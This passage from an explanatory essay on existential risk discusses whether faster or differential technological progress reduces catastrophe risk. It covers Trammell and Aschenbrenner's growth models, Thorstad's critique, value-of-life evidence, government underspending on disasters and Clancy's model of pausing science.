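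Nielsen recommends that independent people with different backgrounds regularly reassess whether a line of work still reduces risk. He also suggests studying which past technologies had surprising effects, and perhaps using prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Regular reassessment seems sensible, although a field's own researchers may resist the conclusion that their work has become dangerous.

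### Low-emission energy

Sandbrink and colleagues take low-emission energy as their model. Solar power began as an expensive substitute for fossil fuels. According to Sandberg, its early supporters may have worried more about fuel running out than about pollution and climate change, which became powerful motives later. Persistent support kept the technology improving until it could compete with fossil fuels.

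The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total quantity ever shipped has doubled, a pattern called Swanson's law. If P₀ is the starting price, the price after n doublings is:

P = P₀ × 0.8ⁿ

Ten doublings increase the total about a thousandfold and reduce the price by about 89 percent. Governments could therefore make solar power cheap sooner by subsidising early buyers, whose purchases helped manufacturers learn and expand. This pattern is good evidence that sustained support can make a technology affordable sooner. It does not prove that purchases caused the whole fall in price, because better designs and advances in other industries also contributed.

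Low-emission energy was easy to classify partly because scientists already knew that burning coal releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet. A solar panel produces electricity without burning anything. Engineers can measure how much carbon dioxide each source emits, whereas judging a missile shield requires guessing how a rival will respond. It also makes little difference who owns the panel, because a hostile country with more solar power is not much more dangerous, and its lower emissions benefit everyone else.

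These features largely match the conditions for a successful technical remedy that Sandberg gives, drawing on work by Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson. The technology should act directly on the cause of the problem, people should be able to judge the result by fairly uncontroversial standards, and researchers should have an existing technology to improve. Solar cells already worked when governments began to support them on a large scale. By contrast, a defence against engineered viruses may have to work against a virus nobody has seen.

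However, clean energy was developed late. People had burned coal on an industrial scale for well over a century before the first practical solar cell, and much of the resulting carbon dioxide will remain in the air for centuries. Clean energy is still worth having because each additional tonne of carbon dioxide makes warming worse. Sandbrink and colleagues also argue that the strategy can help after a harmful technology has spread. But that helps little with a technology that could cause an existential catastrophe the first time someone misuses it.

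The substitutes have risks of their own. *The low-carbon risk society*, a review of published research, identifies 12 trade-offs between risks for each of three innovations: solar energy, electric vehicles and energy-saving improvements to buildings. The count does not show how serious the trade-offs are, and 12 small risks may be much better than one large one. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, also in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that making clean energy cheap will not by itself end political conflict. For example, coal mine owners still lose money, and countries may compete over who manufactures the replacements.

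Even within low-emission energy, nuclear power is harder to classify than solar. A reactor emits very little carbon dioxide, but the equipment that enriches uranium for its fuel can also enrich it for a bomb. Whether a new nuclear programme reduces risk overall therefore depends partly on which country runs it and whether inspectors can see what it does with the uranium.

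## Does danger come from having a technology or from acquiring it?

Even after choosing which technologies should come first, we still have to decide how fast technology as a whole should advance. That depends largely on how much of the danger comes from staying at one level of technology (state risk) and how much from moving to the next (transition risk). Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this mathematically in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Their December 2024 version starts with state risk alone, then lets a government pay for safety, and finally makes the danger depend on the speed of progress. In a December 2025 revision, they express the conclusion in terms of the growth rate that minimizes risk.

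### Faster passage through dangerous levels

In the simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. A given level may include dangerous abilities, such as engineering pathogens, and protective ones, such as making vaccines quickly. The hazard rate δ(A) is the result of both. Technology keeps rising and passes through each level once, so cumulative risk X can be added up either year by year or level by level:

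X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Ȧ is the speed of progress, so 1/Ȧ is the time a society spends at each level of technology. Faster progress doesn't change the hazard at each level, but it shortens the time spent there.

Suppose a society has to get through three stages before it is safe. It spends 50 years at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, 50 years at 0.3 percent and 100 years at 0.05 percent. The stages add 0.05, 0.15 and 0.05 to cumulative risk, and the chance of surviving all of them is about 78 percent. If each stage took half as long at the same yearly hazard, cumulative risk would halve to 0.125 and the chance of survival would rise to about 88 percent.

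Although the faster history carries less total risk, people living through it might well think it was a mistake, because in year 30 they would face a hazard of 0.3 percent rather than the 0.1 percent they would have faced under slower progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down, even when concern for the long term is a reason to speed it up.

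The argument holds only if later levels of technology are safe enough for cumulative risk to be finite. If it is infinite, a catastrophe will eventually happen despite any temporary burst of progress, though a permanent acceleration can sometimes make the risk finite. Suppose the hazard is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology rises by the same amount every year, the hazard falls to a half, a third and a quarter of its first value, and so on, which is too slowly for the total to be finite. If technology rises with the square of time, the hazard falls to a quarter, a ninth and a sixteenth, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first year's hazard.

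If technology stagnates while the hazard stays constant at any level above zero, catastrophe is eventually certain. Returning to an earlier state of technology would not help for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again. If the century kept repeating, with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each time, humanity would have a slightly less than even chance of surviving 14 repeats.

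The result applies only when the whole sequence of technologies arrives earlier. If a wartime programme produces a weapon ten years early but the defence against it still arrives on its original date, the world is exposed for ten more years. In the model, too, risk can increase if technology rises temporarily and then falls back to its old path.

Speed also matters to someone who thinks a catastrophe is unavoidable. A society that stopped developing technology when the risk of catastrophe was 0.01 percent a year would last 10,000 years on average, while one that hurried to a permanent risk of 0.5 percent a year would last about 200. Most people would prefer the first, so pessimists about the long run have a reason to go slowly. The case for speed depends on hope that later technology will be safe.

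### Paying for safety

So far the model gives no grounds for that hope. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner, an imaginary government that weighs consumption against safety. A now also stands for the most that people could consume. They actually consume a share of it, x, and give up the rest for safety. They may do this by paying for services such as pandemic detection or by going without products that the planner bans. The hazard rate is:

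δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here δ̄ is a constant, and α and β measure how strongly the hazard responds to technology and to x, the share consumed. In the paper's illustration, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology alone doubles the hazard, and halving x alone cuts it to a quarter. If technology doubles and people consume the same amount as before, x halves and the hazard falls to 2 × 1/4, or half its previous level.

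Under the assumption that β is larger than α, a society can always become safer by spending all its new wealth on safety. If this assumption were false, people could escape catastrophe only by becoming poorer and poorer, and no change in the speed of progress would save them.

Whether the planner chooses safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number, γ, where the value of an extra dollar is proportional to C^(−γ) and C is consumption. Doubling consumption reduces that value to half if γ is 1, about 35 percent if γ is 1.5, and a quarter if γ is 2.

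The planner gives up consumption until the loss from giving up a little more would equal the benefit of the lower risk. Once safety measures have begun, this leads to:

δ = C^(1−γ) / (βv)

The last symbol, v, is the value the planner places on civilisation's future. If γ is above 1, more consumption eventually adds so little to v that it approaches a ceiling, and the hazard falls as people get richer. With γ at 1.5, the hazard halves each time consumption quadruples. Because consumption grows exponentially, the hazard falls exponentially, and cumulative risk is finite.

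Long-run survival is possible in this model only if γ is above 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, which is too slow. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level, because people's desire for more consumption never weakens enough for them to give up what safety requires.

The paper cites several economic studies that support a value above 1, and its model uses 1.5. Economists usually infer such values from ordinary choices, such as how much people work and save. Those choices are very different from how much a whole civilisation would give up to survive, which the model's most hopeful result depends on.

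In the model, a poor society accepts dangerous technologies as they arrive because it values extra consumption more than a small reduction in risk. As it grows richer, it has more to lose and gains less from further consumption, so it starts to pay for safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls. This pattern is called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar one that economists have proposed for pollution. It would explain why Sagan's time of perils might end.

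Faster growth now lowers risk in two more ways. It brings forward the time when people are rich enough to want strict safety measures. It also makes the future more valuable, which gives the planner a reason to be stricter even before the growth arrives. Making people permanently richer affects policy in much the same way as making the planner more patient, which is what philosophers try to do when they argue for giving the future more weight.

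In the model, the planner makes no sacrifices for safety while the hazard is rising. This is unrealistic, since governments already pay for disease surveillance and guard uranium. According to the paper, a small change to the hazard formula would let safety spending begin during the rise without changing the long-run outcome.

### What a ten-year leap would achieve

To show how much speed might matter, Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world that starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2 percent a year. The hazard rate reaches about 0.1 percent a year by the 75th year, which represents the present, then peaks at nearly 0.2 percent around the 100th year and declines. The chance of long-run survival from the present onwards is about 65 percent.

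They then suppose that all technology suddenly advances by ten years. The world skips ten years in which the hazard would have risen from 0.1 to about 0.12 percent, so cumulative risk falls by 0.011. This multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.011, an increase of about 0.7 percentage points. The first two rows of the table give their results, and the other rows show the same formulas applied to different changes.

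| Change from the present onwards | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 65% |
| All technology leaps ten years ahead | 0.42 | 65.7% |
| All technology halts for ten years, then resumes | 0.44 | 64.4% |
| Growth permanently falls from 2% to 1% a year | at least 0.86 | at most 42% |
| Safety measures cut the hazard by a tenth at all times, at the same speed | 0.39 | 67.9% |

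The 65 percent is not a forecast, because the present hazard was chosen to match a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change and the peak was timed partly to make the graph clear. The comparisons between rows are more informative. A single ten-year leap or halt makes little difference, while a permanent slowdown could be disastrous because it lengthens the time spent at every dangerous level. Cutting the hazard directly by a tenth does about four times as much good as the leap.

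In the simulation, survival also depends on how fast technology grows. Any constant percentage growth rate eventually makes the world safe. But if technology rises only with the fourth power of time, it keeps improving while its percentage growth rate shrinks towards zero. The hazard then falls too slowly, and catastrophe is certain. With the values used in the simulation, technology must rise faster than the fifth power of time for the world to survive.

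### Russian roulette and the urn

If the danger comes from acquiring technologies, acquiring them faster may not help. In Chad Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model, each new discovery carries a small chance of killing everyone. Bostrom's urn is similar, because a black ball does its damage when someone draws it. If humanity eventually performs 100 dangerous experiments, each with a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, it has about a 90.5 percent chance of surviving them all, whether they take 100 years or 50. If it stops for good after 50 experiments, the chance is about 95 percent.

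To allow for other possibilities, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta):

δ = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β

If policy does not change, doubling the speed of technological progress multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each level of technology. It therefore multiplies cumulative risk by 2^(ζ−1).

| ζ | Yearly hazard at double speed | Time at each level | Cumulative risk |
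|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | halved | halved |
| 1 | doubled | halved | unchanged |
| 2 | quadrupled | halved | doubled |

A value of 0 means that all the danger is state risk. A value of 1 gives the Russian roulette model, in which faster progress produces the same technologies sooner. Any catastrophe would then come earlier but be no more likely, as in Ord's argument about advancing progress.

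A value of ζ above 1 means that running experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after another. This might be true if safety inspectors had too many laboratories to check, or if researchers started a second experiment before they understood what had gone wrong in the first. Nobody has measured ζ, and it probably differs between fields. Trammell is now studying how the speed and order of new technologies affect catastrophic risk, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's profile *Philip Trammell*.

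The urn comparison also leaves out learning. If scientists gradually get better at recognising black balls before drawing them, waiting makes each draw safer even when ζ is 1. But they might learn mainly from the draws, for instance by studying minor accidents, in which case they would learn little during a pause.

Stopping technological development is the surest way to avoid transition risk, since a society that develops nothing new performs no dangerous experiments. Jones found that, with γ above 1, his planner would stop at some level of technology because further consumption was not worth the additional risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that this result depends on exact values of α and ζ, so a small change to either can remove it. The result also requires existing technology to be safe, which it isn't in a world with nuclear arsenals.

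Adding a planner makes speed look better again. When faster progress raises the yearly hazard, the planner responds with stricter safety measures. Once such measures have begun, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below:

1 + β/(γ − 1)

If β is 2 and γ is 1.5, the threshold is 5 instead of 1. But survival is possible in this model only if α + ζ is less than β, so ζ could approach 5 only if advanced experiments were much less dangerous than early ones. Before the planner starts to act, the threshold is still 1, and the present falls in that period in the paper's simulation.

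The higher threshold also depends on the kind of safety measure. Suppose two experiments are planned, and people can halve the risk of either by halving their consumption while it takes place. They have to make this sacrifice twice if the experiments happen one after the other, but only once if they happen together. Monitoring sewage for new diseases works like this because the same system can detect an escape from any number of laboratories, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. The paper acknowledges that its formula exaggerates the savings, and it does not present this part as a thorough study of transition risk.

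### When both risks are present

Most societies face both kinds of risk. Suppose that, at the present speed, state risk would contribute 0.1 to cumulative risk and transition risk 0.4, and that ζ is 2. If s is the speed as a multiple of the present one, cumulative risk is:

X = 0.1/s + 0.4s

The total is 0.5 at the present speed and falls to its minimum of 0.4 at half speed, where state risk and transition risk each contribute 0.2. Slowing to half speed raises the chance of survival from about 61 to 67 percent. But if state risk contributed 0.4 and transition risk 0.1 at the present speed, the best speed would be twice the present one. In both cases, the total rises without limit as the speed approaches zero, because the society stays exposed to state risk for longer and longer.

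Trammell and Aschenbrenner's revised paper makes this point in general terms. If transition risk rises steeply with speed, there may be a limit to how fast progress should go, but the safest growth rate is above zero whenever there is any state risk, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter article. The paper's abstract adds that the safest rate "may easily be high", and that below it people do not have to choose between greater consumption and lower cumulative risk.

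Requiring a positive growth rate rules out only a permanent halt. It still allows half the present speed, as the first example shows. Anyone arguing for going faster than now also has to show that the present speed is below the safest one. The safest speed depends on ζ and on the mixture of state and transition risk, and we don't know either well.

### Safety on a fixed calendar

The case for speed also assumes that safety measures will keep up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology makes the world more dangerous, while policies and protective tools make it safer on a schedule that faster research cannot change. The hazard rate is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x is now the danger that those measures leave. After t years, x falls in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², and A grows as (1 + t)^k.

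If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and k is 0.5, then after 99 years technology is 10 times its original level, and safety measures have cut the danger at any given level of technology by a factor of 10,000. By that point the hazard rate is 0.001 percent a year. Cumulative risk over all time is 0.02, so the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 98 percent.

Now suppose k is 1.5. After 99 years, technology is 1,000 times its original level, but the safety measures are no better than in the slower history. The hazard rate is 0.1 percent, and the chance of having survived so far is about 84 percent. The hazard keeps falling, but too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe, so acceleration has reduced the long-run chance of survival from 98 percent to zero.

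Some safety measures take time no matter how fast technology advances. Diplomats do not negotiate faster because laboratories work faster, and governments may need decades to trust one another's inspectors. Other measures, such as vaccines and disease sensors, depend directly on technology. Speeding up technology in general is therefore more dangerous for a society that relies mainly on treaties than for one that relies mainly on air filters. The result also should not be applied to a single field, because in the counterexample dangerous technology arrives earlier but its safeguards do not.

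### Thorstad's criticism

The paper grew out of one that Aschenbrenner (2020) wrote alone, which introduced the existential risk Kuznets curve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that inventors in that model can work on either conventional or safety technology. The hazard rate rises with a society's output of consumption goods and falls with its output of safety. As the society grows richer, it shifts much of its effort to safety. But Aschenbrenner also found that a catastrophe may be impossible to avoid if a larger economy brings much greater risk and research quickly becomes less productive.

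Thorstad considers this the best argument that the time of perils will end, according to *Summary*, a forum post about his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*. But he objects that the model makes consumption the source of danger, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. Consumption is a reasonable measure for climate change, since people who drive and heat their homes less release less carbon dioxide. But it is a poor measure for engineered pathogens, because a country could halve its output of cars and clothes without making a dangerous virus harder to build. If consumption is not the source of the danger, the model gives no strong reason to expect growing wealth to remove it.

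Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model withstands the objection. In that model, technology itself is dangerous, because the hazard always rises with the level of technology, A, unless policy becomes stricter. In their version with transition risk, the hazard also depends on how fast technology grows.

This answers much of the criticism, but consumption still has an important role. Since x equals C/A, their formula for state risk can also be written as:

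δ = δ̄ × C^β / A^(β−α)

If consumption stays the same as technology advances, the hazard falls, because people give up a larger share of what they could have consumed. The model therefore assumes that enough sacrifice can always provide enough safety. That is plausible when the sacrifice pays for better vaccines or disease monitoring. It is less clear what a rich country could buy to stop one determined person among millions from releasing a virus that no defence works against. Thorstad's objection could be restated as a doubt about whether β is larger than α for such technologies.

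### Imperfect policy

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who weighs everyone's interests, but no such planner exists. They say that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their result, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that the present response to existential risk is far from optimal, even for governments that discount the future at ordinary rates.

In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the minister Andrew Leigh gives several reasons to expect too little safety. Future people cannot vote or pay for their own protection. Each country benefits from other countries' precautions and may leave them to bear the cost. Companies profit more from new capabilities than from defences that also help their rivals. Competition can make this worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn,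 2026) models companies racing to build AI with general abilities and finds that a large enough market leads them to race even when success has a negative expected value.

Suppose that, for such reasons, governments give the survival of civilisation only a tenth of its proper weight. With the values used in the simulation, they would begin to act decades later than the ideal planner. Once they did, the hazard at a given level of technology would be about six times as high as under that planner. But the hazard would still fall as people grew richer, so accelerating all technology would still reduce state risk.

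Policy can therefore be quite bad without reversing the result. The danger is greater if policy does not respond to wealth and technology, or responds only after a long delay. Policy then behaves more like the fixed calendar, and faster progress can bring a society to dangerous levels of technology before its safeguards are ready.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that one of the main ways growth lowers risk is by bringing severe regulation sooner. They reject reading their paper as a case against regulation, a mistake that supporters of rapid progress could easily make. They also say that if Andreessen thinks society should never give up much consumption for safety, their work does not support him. In the long run, the planner in their simulation reduces the share of potential consumption that people keep by about 1.2 percent a year, halving it roughly every 58 years. People still grow richer,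 because technology improves by 2 percent a year, but most of what they could have consumed eventually goes to safety.

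## Do richer societies make themselves safer?

The existential risk Kuznets curve depends on people buying more safety as they get richer. For everyday dangers, we can check whether they do.

### What people will pay to avoid death

Economists estimate how much people value safety from what they would give up for it, either by comparing wages in dangerous and safe jobs or by using surveys. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to prevent an average of one death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life.

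The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* pools 276 studies from 49 countries. Across countries, 1 percent more income goes with a value of a statistical life (VSL) that is about 1.1 percent higher. This comparison does not directly show how the VSL changes as a single country grows richer. The estimate based only on changes within countries was 1.6 percent, but its margin of error ran from −1.5 to 4.8 percent.

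The value of a statistical life may also rise more slowly in countries that are already rich. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) used surveys from many countries to estimate that the value rises about 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in income in poorer countries, and 0.55 percent in richer ones. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises analysts to check their results for rich countries with a figure of 0.5 percent. At 0.55 percent, doubling people's income raises the value by only 46 percent, so they would pay a smaller share of their income for the same reduction in risk.

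That would be a problem for Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Long-run survival there requires γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, to be above 1. In the simplest version of the theory, the value of a statistical life is the welfare people get from living, u(C), divided by the welfare they would get from one more dollar, u′(C). When consumption, C, rises by 1 percent, the value rises by this many percent:

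γ + C × u′(C) / u(C)

The second term is positive as long as life is worth living, so γ must be smaller than the measured figure. A figure of 0.55 would therefore put γ well below 1, which is too low. But the economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn estimated a figure of 1.5 to 1.7 from American wages between 1940 and 1980, which allows γ to be above 1. The evidence is therefore unclear on whether γ is above 1, the question that matters most for the model.

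Actual spending gives more support to the idea that richer societies make themselves safer. Americans spent about 5 percent of national income on health in 1960 and more than 17 percent in recent years. Clancy adds that health has taken a growing share of research, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970 (*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, 2024). These are only correlations, and an ageing population would spend more on health anyway.

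### Fewer deaths from the same hazards

We can judge whether this spending works by comparing how many people die when similar hazards strike rich and poor countries. *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) examines annual disaster deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Richer countries had at least as many disasters as poorer ones, but fewer deaths from them.

Two earthquakes in 2010 show how differently richer and poorer countries can fare. Haiti's had a magnitude of 7.0, and estimates of its death toll range from about 100,000 to more than 300,000. Chile's, at magnitude 8.8, released about 500 times as much energy but killed only about 500 people. The comparison exaggerates the effect of wealth, because Haiti's earthquake struck close to a crowded capital and Chile's began offshore. But Chile had also enforced strict building codes for decades, while Haiti barely regulated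 construction.

Building codes require honest inspectors as well as money. Kahn found that democracies and countries with better institutions also suffered fewer deaths. *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Costa, 2012) summarises other research that links lower death tolls to less inequality and corruption. Rich countries tend to have these advantages too, so it is hard to separate the effect of wealth from theirs.

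Growth can also make people less safe at first. Derek Kellenberg and Mushfiq Mobarak (2008) found that deaths from floods, landslides and storms tend to rise with income in poor countries before they fall. A likely reason is that growth draws people to cities on coasts and rivers before those cities can afford good defences. This rise and fall is a small-scale version of the Kuznets curve, for dangers that people have faced many times.

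Air travel has become much safer as wealth and knowledge have grown together. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated that an airline passenger's chance of being killed fell from about 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The risk in the least safe group of countries was still more than 30 times that in the safest. But the safest group included China, which is much poorer than the United States, so a country can get much of the benefit by adopting methods that others have already paid to develop.

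Aviation is unusually well suited to the trial and error that Wildavsky recommended. Each crash kills a limited number of people, investigators usually find the cause, and airlines everywhere can make the same repair. Passengers can also refuse to fly with a dangerous airline.

### Using safety to take more risk

Safety measures may do less good than engineers expect if people respond by taking more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued this in 1975 about the safety equipment, such as seat belts and padded dashboards, that American law had required in new cars since the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without this equipment. Peltzman used earlier trends to predict how many people would have died without the rules, and found that the actual number was no lower. His data suggested that the equipment had saved some people inside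 cars, but that drivers had become less careful and killed more pedestrians.

Later studies mostly found that safety equipment had a smaller effect on how carelessly people drive, or none. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared seat belt use across American states and over time, and found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had claimed. They found no significant evidence that wearing a belt made people drive more carelessly. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) did find that professional racing drivers drove more recklessly in safer cars, but racing drivers have a stronger incentive to speed than most motorists because they win prizes for it. American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023, for many reasons besides safer cars.

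Drivers are unlikely to cancel out the whole benefit of a safety device by taking more risks, because they would have to change their behaviour a lot. If a device halves the chance that a crash kills someone, people would have to crash twice as often for the number of deaths to stay the same. Drivers also have good reason to avoid crashes they expect to survive.

Compensation could be a bigger problem where other people bear most of the extra risk. Suppose a laboratory buys better protective equipment and then starts more dangerous experiments. Its researchers would get the credit for any discoveries, but most of the people an escaped virus could kill live elsewhere. We can learn little about the size of this effect from studies of drivers.

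### Too little spending on catastrophes

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States, despite its wealth, has not paid for the most worthwhile measures against catastrophes. It would have done so if it bought this protection as readily as protection from car crashes. They consider disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Using mainly Ord's estimates, they put the chance of such a disaster from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI at about 17 percent over a century, or 1.85 percent over a decade. On these estimates, the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

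"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" proposes a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. The package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and the paper assumes it would cut the chance of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses. To be cautious, the paper assumes that the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade and discounts it by 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion.

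The weakest part of this calculation is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. The benefits would still match the cost if the reduction were only about 0.06 points. If the true risk is 1.85 percent, the package would need to remove only about a thirtieth of it to break even. But if the risk is ten times lower, the package would need to remove a third of it, which is much harder to believe.

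Shulman and Thornley have a more secure argument for pandemic measures, which does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. They cite an estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. Reducing the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect their measures to cost. If pandemics this bad happen about once a century, the measures would need to prevent only one in five to achieve this. A government could therefore find them worthwhile without any special concern for the distant future.

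### Why governments neglect rare disasters

One reason for the neglect is that officials get very little feedback from rare events. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, a government that cancels the defence against it has about a 96 percent chance of getting through a four-year term without one, and the cancellation will then look like a sensible saving. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, for example, the United States handed out about 85 million respirator masks from its national stockpile, and it had not replaced most of them when Covid arrived.

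Voters may discourage governments from preparing for disasters. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared American disaster spending with presidential election results between 1988 and 2004. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparation, even though each dollar of preparation prevented an estimated $15 of later damage. This may be because relief payments are easier to see than the damage that preparation prevents.

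The benefits of prevention also cross borders. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so only about 4 percent of the lives saved by preventing a worldwide catastrophe would be American. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk over a decade by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and all gain.

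Neglect of later generations probably explains less of the underspending on preventing near-term disasters. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80 percent of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people already alive in 2025. Counting only those people, the package would still be worth $517 billion. Later generations matter much more for dangers that today's voters are unlikely to live to see, and for protection against extinction, where most of the people who would lose are not yet born.

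Governments can respond quickly once a danger becomes visible. Clancy shows that research spending by the US National Institutes of Health roughly follows the number of deaths each disease causes. Its infectious disease institute received large funding increases after AIDS appeared, and again in the 2000s over fears of bioterrorism. In the months after May 2020, about 5 percent of new scientific papers were about Covid.

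The bioterrorism money is an encouraging exception to the rule that many people have to die before policy changes. The anthrax letters of 2001 changed policy after killing five people. Clancy expects that an engineered pandemic would also bring a rapid response, provided humanity survived it.

### Would faster science be worth the danger?

Clancy, an economist at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, tries to compare the benefits of science with one of its worst possible dangers. He imagines stopping science for a year. People would eventually be slightly poorer and die slightly earlier than if research had continued, but small groups would also gain the ability to engineer extremely deadly viruses a year later. He leaves out dangers from AI, partly because companies outside the academic system drive AI progress.

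He introduces the method with a parent who cares about a child and a future grandchild. Without the pause, the child spends one extra year in the dangerous period, with an added chance d of dying. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected cost is 2d lifetimes. The benefit goes to the grandchild, whose lifetime welfare rises by about 0.125 percent through higher income and 0.261 percent through longer life. The two sides balance when:

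2d = 0.125% + 0.261%

This gives a break-even danger of about 0.2 percent a year. Clancy's fuller models include later generations and the time discoveries take to spread. He assumes 74 years between research and its average effect on income and health around the world, while a virus could spread in weeks. In these models, the break-even danger falls to between 0.13 and 0.15 percent a year, roughly the same as repeating the Covid deaths of 2021 every year.

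He used the 2022 forecasting tournament to estimate the actual danger. The forecasts imply that each year would become more dangerous once the technology had spread, and the table shows by how much. The last row gives how much the future would have to be worth for a pause to be better, measured in years of the welfare of everyone now alive. The ranges reflect different models of how science affects health.

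| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of dying, per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Break-even chance of dying, ignoring extinction | 0.13–0.15% | 0.13–0.15% |
| Added chance of extinction, per year | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| Value of the future at which a pause becomes better | about 19,000–91,000 years | about 95–470 years |

If extinction is impossible, science is clearly worthwhile on either group's forecast, since even the experts' figure is less than a third of the break-even point. Extinction changes the answer because it would also destroy everything that might come later. On the experts' forecast, anyone who thinks the future is worth more than about 500 years of present welfare should prefer the pause. That threshold rises to tens of thousands of years on the superforecasters' forecast.

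Clancy thinks the superforecasters are more likely to be right. Participants who were better at predicting what others would say tended to give lower extinction risks, so they may have understood the arguments better. The people most worried about AI also gave much higher chances of natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts, which suggests they are pessimistic in general. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, and there were only 14 biosecurity experts.

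He gives the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being right. If the experts are right instead, he sees an even chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, so a pause would come too late, and another even chance that faster science would shorten the dangerous period by producing defences sooner. Faster science is not worth the extinction risk only if the experts are right and neither of these possibilities holds, which has about a 6 percent chance (1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2).

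A 6 percent chance still matters when the possible loss is so large. Multiplying it by the experts' extinction figure gives about 0.0014 percent a year, nine times the superforecasters' figure. On the lower figures in the table, the future would then need to be worth only about 2,000 years of present welfare for a pause to look better. This rough calculation leaves out the chance that faster science prevents extinction, and including it could reverse the answer. Clancy declines to draw a conclusion this way because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. He recommends speeding up science in general and paying separately to reduce its dangers.

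Clancy's model can also be used to test whether extra knowledge would make up for the danger it brings. If the dangerous period would last about 50 years, starting it a year earlier adds about 2 percent to the time people spend in it, so the extra science would have to cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2 percent to compensate. Clancy estimates that a year of science normally reduces ordinary mortality by only about 0.26 percent. Research aimed directly at defences might do much better, but the average year of research probably would not.

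### Which risks wealth reduces

The wealth effect is well supported for dangers that occur often, kill people visibly and leave survivors able to improve their defences, such as transport accidents, common diseases, and most earthquakes and storms.

Natural pandemics only partly fit the pattern of societies becoming safer as they get richer. Rich countries produced Covid vaccines within a year, but more than a million Americans still died, and it may be decades before another pandemic tests the world's preparations.

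Wealth gives governments the means to protect people from engineered pandemics and nuclear war, but there is little evidence that they will use those means in time. Governments can also use their wealth to create these dangers. The United States and the Soviet Union were richer than they had ever been when the world's nuclear arsenals peaked at roughly 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. Most of those warheads are now gone, mainly because of arms control and the end of the Cold War rather than rising wealth.

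## What happened when technologies were slowed or banned

The superpowers agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals after they had built them. People have also tried to slow or ban other technologies, sometimes before anyone had used them. These attempts give a fair idea of when this works, and economists have estimated what a few of them cost.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

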